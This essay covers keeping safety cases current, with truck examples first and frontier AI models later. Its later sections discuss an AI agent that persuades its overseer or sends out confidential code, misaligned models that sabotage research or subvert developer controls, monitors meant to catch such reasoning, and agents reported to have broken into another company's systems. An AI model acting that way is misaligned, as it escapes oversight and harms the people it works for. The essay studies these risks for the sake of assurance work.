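An engineer who changes the truck needs to know which parts of its safety case the change puts in doubt. She can't reread the whole case each time. The safety case for one air traffic control system runs to more than 500 pages and refers to about 400 other documents, according to *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024). A diagram of the argument can help because its arrows show which claims depend on which evidence.

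### Following a change through the argument

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, turn this idea into a two-phase method. In the damage phase, engineers notice a change, put a cross over the parts of the GSN diagram that it affects directly, and follow the arrows to everything else it may affect. In the recovery phase, they choose a repair and rebuild the argument, starting with the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence. A repair can damage another part of the argument, so engineers may have to repeat both phases several times.

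If an engineer changes a goal or a piece of evidence, she follows the arrows to check the claims it supports, anything that supports it, and the context attached to it. She has more to check if she changes a context element, because the context applies to the goal it is attached to and to every goal below that one.

Kelly and McDermid demonstrate the method on the control computer of a nuclear reactor, which must respond to a dangerous condition within five seconds. One branch of the argument uses an analysis of the program code, which gives a worst-case response time of 2.7 seconds. Another uses tests, in which the slowest response took 2.4 seconds. If engineers later find a flaw in the analysis tool, the first branch fails, but the tests still support the five-second claim by a wide margin. The engineers could accept a weaker argument, postpone the repair, replace the branch with a different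 one, or rerun the analysis with a corrected tool, which is the option Kelly and McDermid prefer. If the new result were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would only have to change one number in the argument.

Suppose the manufacturer of the truck's front camera discontinues the model, and the team fits a newer one with higher resolution. The software uses the camera to read road signs and lane markings, and it also compares the camera image with the visibility sensor's reading, a check the team set up so that mud on the sensor in July would no longer stop the truck. To trace the effects of the change, the team needs links from the camera to the entries in the hazard log and the FMEA that mention it, from those entries to goals, and from goals to tests.

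| Linked item | Why it may be in doubt | What the team decides |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA row: a blocked washer nozzle leaves the camera dirty | The new housing has a different shape | Analyse the row again |
| G1.1.1, road type, with its test drives | The software has never read signs through the new lens | Repeat a sample of the drives, including motorway diversions |
| G1.1.2, snowfall, with its 400 test runs | The camera now provides the check on a caked sensor | Repeat the runs with a caked or silent sensor, and keep the rest |
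| G1.2, leaving the ODD, with its replays | The replays use trips recorded with the old camera | Keep them, because they test a late weather feed and use no images |
| G1.3, starting the manoeuvre, with its timed tests | Larger images take longer to process | Measure the extra delay |
| G1.4, stopping in a safe place | Nothing, since it has no evidence to lose | Leave it open |

Following links fills in the first two columns, but an engineer has to fill in the third. Kelly and McDermid stress that their rules find possible damage, and that somebody who knows the system must decide which of it is real. They also advise engineers to record the reason whenever they decide a change has no effect, as the team did for G1.2. If the team later uses the camera to help recognise the edge of the ODD, they will see from the note that the old decision no longer holds.

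Which goals the team rechecks depends on where it attached the description of the truck's sensors in the diagram. If it attached the description to the top goal, G1, every goal below inherits that context, so the new camera puts the whole argument in doubt. If it attached the description only to G1.1.1 and G1.1.2, it has far less to check, but it could overlook the slower image processing because nothing prompts it to look at G1.3. For a safety-critical part, the extra checks are probably worth the time.

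Kelly and McDermid recommend building arguments that can withstand some change, either by using independent kinds of evidence, as in the reactor example, or by leaving a safety margin, which they compare to a car's "crumple zone". Suppose the truck's manoeuvre started within 35 seconds in the old tests, against a limit of 60. If the new camera adds three seconds, the team can measure that delay on a workbench and keep the old track tests. The team should also record that the margin has shrunk from 25 seconds to 22, or the next team may assume those three seconds are still available.

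Where real damage to the argument remains, the engineers can weaken the claim, restrict the context or find more evidence. Until it has repeated the snow tests, the truck's team could ban trips when snow is forecast. The ban would have almost no effect if the new camera arrives in July, but in January it could stop the business for days at a time, and managers would press the engineers to accept the old evidence.

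### What the links leave out

GSN arrows don't record how one piece of evidence depends on another, which Kelly and McDermid describe as a limit of their method. The truck's fault tree for driving too fast in snow contains an estimate of how often the camera and the visibility sensor fail together. That estimate came partly from the FMEA, so a new FMEA row for the camera may change the tree. Engineers need a separate record of these links and have to trace them before they use the diagram. The SysML model behind the generated safety case for the collision avoidance system can hold some of the links, but only if somebody enters them.

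Tracing links cannot reveal a hazard that nobody has listed. Suppose the new camera has a heated housing, and the old one did not. In light snow, flakes melt on the housing, and the water runs down onto the visibility sensor below it and freezes. The hazard log has no entry for this, so no goal covers it, and an engineer could follow every link correctly without finding it. The repeated snow tests might reveal the ice, but only if each run lasts long enough for it to form. The team therefore has to repeat the hazard analysis for the new part as well as trace the links from the old one. It also helps to ask how the new part affects its neighbours, since a list of the camera's own failures would not include a heater that works correctly.

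*Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review of published methods, finds that those that follow links also tend to flag more of the safety case than a change really affects, seldom measure the size of the effect, and give guidance for only a few kinds of change. It also reports that companies still do the work by hand, which is expensive and leads to mistakes.

Too many warnings can be dangerous. Kelly and McDermid describe train drivers who hear a warning buzzer more often than necessary and learn to cancel it without thinking. If an engineer has to clear 60 flagged items before every release and perhaps five of them matter, they could fall into the same habit. A reviewer can check for this by asking for the reasons behind a few "no effect" decisions.

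### Noticing that a claim has stopped being true

The train drivers' habit is also a change that nobody decided on, so no change request would start an impact analysis. The safety argument assumed that drivers respond to the buzzer, and that assumption gradually became false while the equipment stayed the same. The operator has to take measurements to notice this kind of change.

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false, and someone has to investigate. Loba and colleagues apply this idea from UL 4600 to claims about the truck. For the claim that the software determines snowfall correctly (G1.1.2), they suggest the false-negative rate, which is the share of heavy snowfalls that the software fails to recognise. For G1.3, they suggest the share of minimal risk manoeuvres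 that end with the truck in a safe state.

The two indicators cover different failures. The manoeuvre indicator counts only manoeuvres that the truck has started, so it would not register a truck that never noticed the snow. The snowfall indicator would not register a truck that recognised the snow but stopped in a live lane. The manoeuvre indicator would also supply the first field evidence about G1.4, because it records where the truck ends up as well as whether it begins to stop.

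The truck can't log snow it fails to detect, so the company needs an independent record to measure the false-negative rate, such as data from weather stations along the motorway or notes from a person who reviews the camera images after each winter trip.

The company also has to choose its threshold for investigating knowing that it will see few misses. Suppose the trucks meet heavy snow 50 times in a winter, and the company investigates if they fail to recognise it at least twice. If the true miss rate is 1 per cent, there is about a 9 per cent chance of two or more misses, so the company would investigate a healthy system roughly one winter in eleven. If the rate has risen to 5 per cent, the chance is about 72 per cent, so the company would fail to notice the problem in more than a quarter of winters. Investigating after a single miss would catch the higher rate in about 92 per cent of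 winters, but would also raise a false alarm in about 39 per cent of winters when the rate was still 1 per cent. The single-miss rule seems the better choice, given the harm a truck could do in a snowstorm it has not recognised.

Data accumulates faster for some indicators. The team estimated in its fault tree how often snow blocks the visibility sensor, and the trucks can count blocked sensors every day without anybody coming close to harm. If the count is ten times the estimate, the engineers learn that part of their argument is wrong long before they could learn it from the false-negative rate.

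All these indicators track claims already in the argument. The ice from the heated camera housing would raise the number of blocked sensors, so an indicator for a known problem would help reveal an unlisted one. But a hazard that affects none of the measured quantities would go unnoticed. The company can add a general indicator, such as the number of unplanned stops that match no entry in the hazard log, and investigate each of those stops.

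### Responding to a breach

Loba and colleagues propose a life cycle for the safety argument that includes indicators. The life cycle begins with a template, which engineers revise many times as they develop the vehicle. After launch, the team maintains the argument using field data, new standards and laws, and lessons from incidents. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the team looks for the root cause and chooses among three responses.

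Recalibration changes the threshold or an assumption behind it, but not the structure of the argument. Loba and colleagues expect many breaches of this kind in the early months of commercial service. For example, the company might count a missed snowfall whenever a weather station reports heavy snow and a nearby truck does not. If the station is on a hill 10 kilometres from the road, some of those misses will be false, and the team should change the way it counts them.

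A structural update changes the argument itself, usually because the vehicle or its ODD has to change. If the software does miss too much snow, Loba and colleagues would consider narrowing the ODD or changing the sensors. Either change would require new or different goals, and new sensors would also require another round of tracing links.

The missing goal for starting the manoeuvre required a meta-structural update, which corrects the template. If the truck's company had used the same template for a driverless bus, its engineers should check the bus too. Loba and colleagues mainly discuss future projects, but a flaw in a template also affects vehicles already on the road.

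Recalibrating a threshold takes the least work of any response to a breach, so it is the easiest to abuse. A manager can raise the permitted miss rate for snow from 2 to 4 per cent, and the dashboard will stop showing a breach. The Nimrod team did something similar when it classed an unexamined fire hazard as tolerable. To guard against this, someone who isn't responsible for the launch schedule should approve every new threshold, and the team should recalculate the risk at the top of the argument. If the trucks miss twice as much snow, the estimated rate of crashes in snow also doubles, and the executives who accepted the old rate have to decide whether to accept the new one.

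Loba and colleagues say that a deployed vehicle should never be without a valid argument. This is the right aim, but the trucks are still on the road while engineers investigate a breach. The company therefore needs to decide in advance what the fleet does until the breach is explained. If the snowfall indicator is breached, for example, the company could cancel trips with snow in the forecast until the engineers know the cause. The life cycle is a proposal based on earlier literature and expert opinion. Loba and colleagues illustrate it with their small snowfall argument but have not yet shown how it works for a fleet in service.

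### How many miles does a release need?

Indicators for rare events run into a statistical limit. Suppose the company claims that its trucks stop in a live lane at most once per 100,000 miles, and that the trucks have driven n miles without doing so. If such stops happen at random at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

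e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

To support a rate of at most one event per 100,000 miles, the fleet therefore has to drive 300,000 miles without an event. About 17 trucks that together drive 20,000 miles a week need 15 weeks to do this. If the company releases new software every two weeks, each version drives only 40,000 miles. Even with no events in that distance, the evidence supports only a rate below 7.5 per 100,000 miles, which is seven and a half times the claimed limit.

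The trucks could meet the claim and still fail to demonstrate it in 300,000 miles. If their true rate were exactly one event per 100,000 miles, they would have only a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without an event. If the rate were ten times lower, the chance would be 74 per cent. A single event in the period raises the distance needed to about 474,000 miles, or 24 weeks. A company that expects to demonstrate its claim in service should therefore build a truck that does much better than the claim, or allow for more miles.

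A larger fleet shortens the wait. At 200,000 miles a week, the trucks could cover the distance in a week and a half, which fits between two releases. But a larger fleet helps only with events that can happen anywhere at any time. Software released in June will not be driven in snow before October, however large the fleet, and serious crashes are so rare that no plausible fleet could test their rate for each release.

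### Carrying old evidence over to new software

A company that releases software every two weeks can still make the claim if miles driven with earlier versions count towards the new one. Suppose the earlier versions drove 300,000 miles and the new one has driven 40,000, all without stopping in a live lane. If all the old miles count, the upper bound on the rate of such stops is about 0.9 per 100,000 miles, and the claim holds. If none count, the bound is 7.5. To bring it down to one per 100,000, the company has to count at least 260,000 of the old miles, or 87 per cent. The result therefore depends almost entirely on an engineering judgement about how similar the versions are.

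The safety case has to contain an argument for that judgement. It could consist of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows everything that changed | Comparison of code, learned models, training data and settings with the earlier version | A file comparison can't show the side effects of retraining |
| Both versions make the same decisions wherever the change should have no effect | Replays of recorded trips through both versions | Recordings contain few rare situations |
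| Where their decisions differ, the new one is at least as safe | Review of the differences, simulation and track tests | A recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted to a different decision |
| The old miles resemble the miles ahead | Records of routes, weather and traffic | Summer miles provide little evidence about snow |
| Service so far gives no reason for doubt | Indicators from the first trucks with the new version | Forty thousand miles will seldom reveal a rare problem |

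The argument is much harder to keep current when the hardware changes. Recordings from the old camera do not contain what the new camera would have seen, so a replay cannot compare the two. The company could mount both cameras on a few trucks for some weeks, using the old one for driving, and measure from the paired recordings how often the software reaches a different conclusion. This would take some time but let the company keep much of its evidence.

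Small changes also add up. The company releases seven or eight versions in 15 weeks, and each may differ only slightly from the one before. An engineer who compares each version only with its predecessor could approve every step without noticing that the current software drives quite differently from the software that gathered most of the miles. She should also compare the current version with older ones, and stop counting a version's miles once the differences become too large to review.

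The company could also release safety-critical changes less often. Changes to the map display in the operations centre could go out every fortnight, while changes to how the truck chooses a stopping place wait for a quarterly release with more testing. The team would have to show that the two kinds of change are separate. Nouri and colleagues sort the obstacles to fast and safe releases into 11 groups, which suggests that no single fix will be enough.

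### Safety cases that update themselves

Several research groups want software to do part of this work. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). Roughly, a dynamic safety case is connected to live data from the system in service, so new readings can strengthen, weaken or reopen a claim. They explained the principles and a life cycle with an aviation example, then listed what a formal version would need.

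Progress since then has been slow. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) still listed indicators and safety case updates as current work. The slides also describe the traditional view that an argument should not need frequent updates, and that having to update it after operation means it was invalid to begin with. Kelly and McDermid disagree, because an argument written before launch relies on predictions that experience will almost inevitably correct. For a truck that gets new software every fortnight, they are surely right. But the traditional view contains a useful warning, because nobody can test a company's claims if it constantly adjusts them to fit the latest data.

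The truck's safety case could be linked to its operations centre, which already receives data from every vehicle. Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, propose a similar link at NASA between the safety case and the ground control system that monitors an autonomous vehicle. A controller could then see that a claim had become doubtful while there was still time to act.

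Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, apply the idea to collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence. They write that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce", so they start from the robots' safety standards and look for indicators that engineers can extract from the argument and measure during operation. They also propose a digital twin, a simulation kept in step with the real robot, to cover situations that the robot has not met. Cobots are a sensible place to begin because their standards limit speed and contact force, which a robot can measure directly, whereas the truck has no direct way to measure snow that it failed to detect.

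Commercial tools also exist. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* (Cârlan, 2023) describes software from Edge Case Research that combines a "live" safety case with hazard tracking and test coordination for makers of automated vehicles. This is the vendor's own account, so a customer would still need to ask how many real problems the tool has caught and how many false alarms it has raised.

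### Rebuilding the argument automatically

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, have built a more specific tool. Their example is a wheeled robot that patrols a nuclear storage site and measures radiation. It slows down when the reading passes one threshold and stops at a higher one. They describe the robot's behaviour in a mathematical model and list the properties it should have, such as a low probability of entering a forbidden zone. A program called PRISM then checks each property against the whole model, whereas a test covers only the runs it includes.

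As Abeywickrama and colleagues describe it, their plugin starts when an engineer saves the property file. It runs PRISM, reads the results and writes a new GSN argument, in which each property becomes a goal with its formula as context and the PRISM result as evidence. This removes the risk that somebody copies a number wrongly or forgets to update a goal after a new analysis. An engineer who changed only the model, for example by raising the probability of a radiation spike, would apparently have to save the property file again to update the argument.

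People using the plugin still need to read the formulas carefully. One formula in the list requires that, at some point, radiation is at warning level while the robot is in its slow mode. Its description makes the stronger claim that a warning-level reading "always" triggers the slow mode. A robot that slowed down for the first warning and ignored the second could satisfy the formula. The plugin would still write a goal and attach a correct result to it, so only someone who compared the formula with its intended meaning would notice the difference.

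Abeywickrama and colleagues also want monitors to reopen a goal when an assumption fails or confidence in it drops below a set level, and they want each goal to be labelled with an estimate of the work needed to renew its evidence. Engineers could then automatically renew evidence that takes little work and review the most important claims themselves. For now, people add these labels by hand, and monitoring and responding to later changes are future work. The robot is an illustrative scenario, so the results describe a model and not how a real machine behaves on site.

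For the truck, formal checking could show that the software always starts the manoeuvre after the visibility reading falls below the threshold, provided that the model matches the software. It could not show that the reading is correct when ice covers the sensor, so G1.1.2 would still need tests and field data.

### Drafts by language models

A language model can write a safety argument in seconds, and Sivakumar tested how well GPT-4 does it. The model first answered 19 questions about GSN, doing well on most but giving the wrong shapes for assumptions and justifications. It then drafted safety cases for an X-ray machine, a machine learning component and a car's lane management system, and Sivakumar compared each draft with a published safety case for the same system.

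Overlap in wording averaged only 0.05 on one scale from 0 to 1 and 0.02 on another, but cosine similarity, which compares the overall meaning of two texts and is 1 for a perfect match, averaged between 0.86 and 0.89. Assessors also rated how reasonable the drafts were, with 2 meaning "mostly reasonable" and 3 "moderately reasonable", so lower scores are better. The averages were 2.69 for the machine learning component and 2.31 for the X-ray machine. The thesis gives 2 for the lane system, but the four scores behind that figure average 2.45, so the three systems' scores were closer than reported.

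High cosine similarity is weak evidence that an argument is sound. Two safety cases for the same truck would both discuss snow, sensors, speed and stopping, so they would score as similar even if one left out G1.4. The assessors' ratings are more informative, but "mostly reasonable" is a poor standard for a document in which one missing goal can matter more than 50 good ones. The comparison may also overstate GPT-4's ability, because the safety cases were published and could have been in its training data.

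GPT-4 is old by 2026 standards, and newer models would probably write better drafts. That would not show whether a model can keep an argument current, because Sivakumar tested writing from scratch. To maintain an argument, a model must identify what has changed on the truck, which goals the change affects, and which facts are missing from the documents it receives. It must also leave the unaffected parts unchanged, because if it rewrote the whole argument every fortnight, reviewers would have to reread it all.

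A model may be more useful for suggesting doubts than for writing claims. It could read the description of the new camera and suggest how the camera might affect other parts, including the heater and the sensor below it. An engineer can dismiss a bad suggestion in a minute, although a long list of them would bring back the problem of the train drivers and their buzzer. If the model fails to suggest the ice, a team that still does its own hazard analysis is no worse off than before.

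Researchers could test this with changes whose effects are already known. For each of, say, 50 past changes, they would give the model a company's safety case from before the change and a description of the change, then ask which goals and tests the change puts in doubt. They could count the affected goals that the model missed and the unaffected ones that it flagged, and give the same task to experienced engineers and to a tool that only follows links. The changes should include some that caused trouble through a hazard missing from the log, because following links cannot reveal such hazards.

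## Can the approach be used for general-purpose AI systems?

Language models that help engineers draft safety arguments may also need safety arguments themselves. Developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build general-purpose AI models that can write code, search the web and operate other software. The most capable are known as frontier models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal that developers should be able to explain why such a system is safe enough to develop or release, with a safety case as one way to do so. Hazard analysis is harder to apply to these models than to a truck, because it starts from the hazards of a known system doing a known job.

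### How a general-purpose model differs from a truck

Suppose the truck company gives its operations centre an AI assistant built on a model it rents from an outside developer. At first, the assistant only summarises weather reports.

The truck's engineers know from its ODD which roads and weather their evidence has to cover, but the assistant has no such boundary. Staff can ask it to interpret a sensor log, draft a message to the police or advise whether a truck should continue through snow. The company can forbid requests for driving advice, but a tired operator can easily break that rule. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that prompts, connected tools and users' working habits strongly affect a model's behaviour, so nobody can assess its safety separately from the system around it.

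The truck's team decided that the software should recognise snow, built that function and then tested it. Developers of a language model instead train it on huge amounts of text with a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover its abilities afterwards. Their tests cover the abilities they thought to look for, so users may later find others.

The system can also gain tools after release. The truck company might connect the assistant to the software that cancels trips, and later to the software that messages the trucks. An assistant with ten tools can use them in 1,023 combinations, and an eleventh tool raises that to 2,047. Most combinations will be harmless, but the company can't test them all. The outside developer may also replace the model without asking the truck company. A contract can require the snow sensor's supplier to report changes to the sensor, but a model's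 developer may not know everything that changed in a new version.

Finally, people disagree about what belongs on the list of hazards, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Even one company's documents can differ on this. Google DeepMind's safety framework evaluates dangerous abilities in three categories: misuse, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Another DeepMind paper also discusses harm from ordinary mistakes and from interactions between many AI systems, which the framework does not cover.

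### What STPA adds

Developers' published safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting as ways to identify hazards, but they describe no systematic method. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies one, STPA. An important advantage of STPA here is that an analyst doesn't need to understand the inside of the model. She can treat the model as one controller among several, alongside the people who use it, the teams who oversee it and the software that limits it.

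The case study concerns a company that uses an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness in its own research and wants to stop the agent from sending out confidential code. Mylius followed the usual four steps and compared the results with an existing outline of a safety case for the same situation. The analysis brought out several causes that the outline had not made explicit:

- Managers delay a shutdown because they want to finish important research, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them.
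- The agent persuades the person who checks its work to approve something suspicious.
- A command to erase the agent's memory fails because of a software bug, and nothing checks whether it worked.
- The designers assume that the agent will use its access to files only for its assigned tasks.

The first cause is the most useful finding. No test of the agent would reveal it, because it concerns who in the company can insist on a shutdown. The second combines a technical weakness with a human one, since the agent must be able to both reach the checker and persuade them. An analysis that considered the software and the staff separately could miss it.

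This is still modest evidence for STPA. The earlier outline was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. There was also no comparison with a team that spent the same time brainstorming without STPA. The example is hypothetical, so no company's staff could correct the diagram of who controls what.

Mylius assumed that a company had already identified 18 hazards, then used STPA to analyze one of them and developed scenarios for four unsafe control actions. STPA therefore helped to explain how a known hazard could arise, but it did little to settle which hazards belong on the list, and the disagreement about general-purpose models begins with that question.

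Mylius recommends that a developer start with a small trial, in which one or two people analyse a single threat and record the cost and any scenarios that existing methods had missed. Two Google engineers once did something similar for the reliability of the company's online services, working part-time for five months. According to the published account, an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the judgement was made after the incidents, when useful warnings are easier to recognise.

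### Making changes traceable

Mylius also sets out a scheme for turning STPA results into a safety case. It resembles the six-level structure that Ahlbrecht and colleagues generate from a system model, but uses Claims-Argument-Evidence instead of GSN. The table applies Mylius's scheme to the truck company's assistant, with invented entries.

| Level | Entry for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The assistant is safe to use in the operations centre |
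| Loss | Somebody dies or suffers injury |
| Hazard | A truck drives on in heavy snow |
| Control action | An operator orders the truck to stop |
| Unsafe control action | The operator does not give the order when heavy snow begins |
| Loss scenario | The assistant's summary omits a snow warning, and the operator no longer reads the original |
| Mitigation and evidence | The screen shows every original warning beside the summary; trials show that operators notice them |

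Each level supports the one above it. If the company later lets the assistant cancel trips, the team adds a control action, considers the four ways the command could be unsafe, and follows the links up to the hazards it affects. The team can leave the other branches alone if the new command does not change anything they rely on. After an incident, the team follows the links down. For example, if operators stop looking at the original warnings, the team can go straight to the scenario and the trials that no longer hold.

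The links help less when only the model changes. Suppose the outside developer replaces the model with a version that writes smoother summaries but leaves out more warnings. The diagram of controllers and commands stays the same, so nobody has a new row to analyse. To catch this, the team would have to write down which abilities each branch depends on and repeat the relevant tests for every version. Mylius's scheme allows for this. STPA can show where safety depends on a limit to what the model can do, and the developer can use that to decide what to test.

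Mylius is too optimistic in suggesting that the scheme can build confidence that a safety case has not missed any causes. Like other arguments built from STPA, the scheme covers only the scenarios that the team listed.

### What outsiders found in DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Its top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. In April 2026, six reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They used Assurance 2.0, a framework that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-created, so they had an interest in showing that it works. However, most of their objections are easy to understand without knowing the framework.

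First, DeepMind did not define the system. Readers cannot tell whether the safety case covers the model alone, or also its memory, its tools and the software that directs it. DeepMind limited the case to "internal deployment", but this could mean deployment within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. To continue their analysis, the reviewers drew their own diagram of the system with eleven components, including the people who set tasks and approve results. DeepMind's evidence concerned only one of these components, the model.

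The top claim also depends on what "severe harm" means, and the safety case does not define it. Elsewhere, DeepMind has written that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers reply that, until society agrees, the developer has to state what scale of harm it means. They set their own threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

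The reviewers also found no hazard log, a structured record of hazards and their causes, consequences and severity. DeepMind described three ways in which a model might do damage, by sabotaging code, research or decisions. The reviewers call these a useful starting point, but found no argument that the list was complete. DeepMind may have this material but not have published it.

The reviewers tested completeness by looking for other routes to severe harm. In one, a model with no harmful aims usually does its work well, so staff hand over more and more to it until they no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice a mistake or intervene. The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's argument that a misaligned model would need great skill at acting covertly to cause severe harm. They pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers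 although nobody was hiding anything. That failure suggests that access to an important system and a weak check can be enough.

They also borrowed the three ratings from the car industry's HARA. They rated severity as high, thought exposure could be high if staff across Google use the model, and found controllability uncertain because a model might get round its overseers. Together, these ratings call for very rigorous evidence. The reviewers think this evidence should cover the company's processes and culture as well as its product, as it does in the arguments for automated vehicles from Aurora and the Open Autonomy framework.

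DeepMind listed several doubts about its own argument, which is more than many developers do. But it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. It also set no risk target, so readers can't tell how much evidence would be enough.

The plan for keeping the safety case up to date was similarly vague. DeepMind expected the safety case to cover "immediate successors" within four months, but did not tie this to any measurable condition. Time is a poor measure because the developer spends those months trying to make its models more capable, and some of the abilities it wants, such as better planning, could also invalidate the safety case. The reviewers ask for explicit triggers for reassessment, such as a jump in ability, a wider deployment or a near miss. These would work much like the safety performance indicators for the truck.

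The review took three months, with each person working about one day a week. If it had begun the day DeepMind published the safety case, only one of the four months would have remained when it ended. Six people working full time could do the same work in about three weeks, so regular outside review is possible if somebody pays for it.

The reviewers held DeepMind's safety case to the standard for a release decision. DeepMind may have intended it as a research exercise, which would not need everything that a release decision requires. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field and aren't unique to DeepMind. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the main text of the review does not report its response.

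### An argument that expects updates

Lee and colleagues address the problem of upkeep more directly. They reviewed 112 studies and proposed four argument patterns for AI systems. The continuous-evolution pattern is for systems that developers update and redeploy. The other three cover abilities that testers discover only by evaluation, comparisons without an agreed correct answer, and decisions that depend on a threshold.

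As with the truck, retraining or new equipment can make old evidence invalid, so Lee and colleagues want a team to trace its claims across versions and renew the evidence as the system changes. They also want each claim to include the conditions under which it holds. The truck company might write, "With this version of the model, with no ability to send commands, and with the original warnings on the screen, the assistant does not cause operators to miss heavy snow." The company would have to reassess this claim if it changed the model version, gave the assistant a new ability or redesigned the screen.

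A conditional claim is easier to maintain than "the assistant is safe", but the company has to check that the conditions match what people do. If operators can copy the assistant's suggestions into the command system, the claim that it cannot send commands is technically correct but misleading about its influence. The company could also add conditions until the claim covers almost nothing.

Lee and colleagues also propose a registry in which oversight bodies could store verified safety cases, compare systems and trace changes. Such a registry would help with driverless vehicles too, since California does not require regular updates for a commercial fleet. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. One example can show how to fill in the templates, but not whether teams who use them notice more outdated claims than other teams.

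### What developers have promised

Developers have changed their commitments quickly. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that Anthropic planned to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026, so the 2025 wording is no longer a reliable guide to its commitments.

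OpenAI went further after its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for "structured safety documentation" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Ideally, the documentation would be good enough to count as a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and did not propose requiring it for every run.

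The statement still matters because it moves the argument to an earlier point in development. A truck developer can usually keep an unfinished truck on a test track, but an AI agent that can use tools might reach other people's computers while it is still learning. A review that starts just before release therefore comes too late.

Under OpenAI's guidelines for training frontier AI, several senior managers review each safety case, and any of them can veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The managers who lead the training are accountable for the safety case, and it counts in their performance reviews. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't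 apply to internal use or public release.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The report adds that every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases as a process and that a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development. About seven weeks earlier, it had called safety cases an aspiration. Outsiders would have to read one to know whether it is a thorough argument or a short approval form.

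Some outsiders will see part of the evidence. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. As quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI described their work as "complementing our safety cases", which leaves open whether they will audit the safety cases themselves. Apollo will assess four claims:

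- Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' controls.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not tried it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These claims are specific enough to check, but they all concern a model that works against its developers. All four could be true while staff slowly lose their understanding of their own systems, as in the DeepMind reviewers' example.

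The assessors' access is also narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, as reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Talking to employees matters most for causes like the first one Mylius found, because an assessor can't learn from a model whether managers pressured staff to delay a shutdown.

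According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the company agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. It also has legal duties, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The safety case guidelines, however, are the company's own, and it expects to revise them.

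In a later proposal, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that every developer should prove it has adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass an agreed level of ability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have. By contrast, the truck's developer must satisfy the California DMV before it gets a permit. The proposal also needs a reliable measure of ability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

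Nobody outside these companies can yet follow a full safety case from publication to a decision. DeepMind published an argument but did not make clear whether it affected the release. OpenAI says safety cases are part of its process, but its September and November posts describe guidelines and procedures, so readers cannot use them to check the argument for a particular model.

### Is it too early?

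People disagree about using hazard-based arguments in AI development, and each side is partly right. Some think the arguments would bring needed discipline, while others think they are premature because the hazards are unknown and the evidence is weak.

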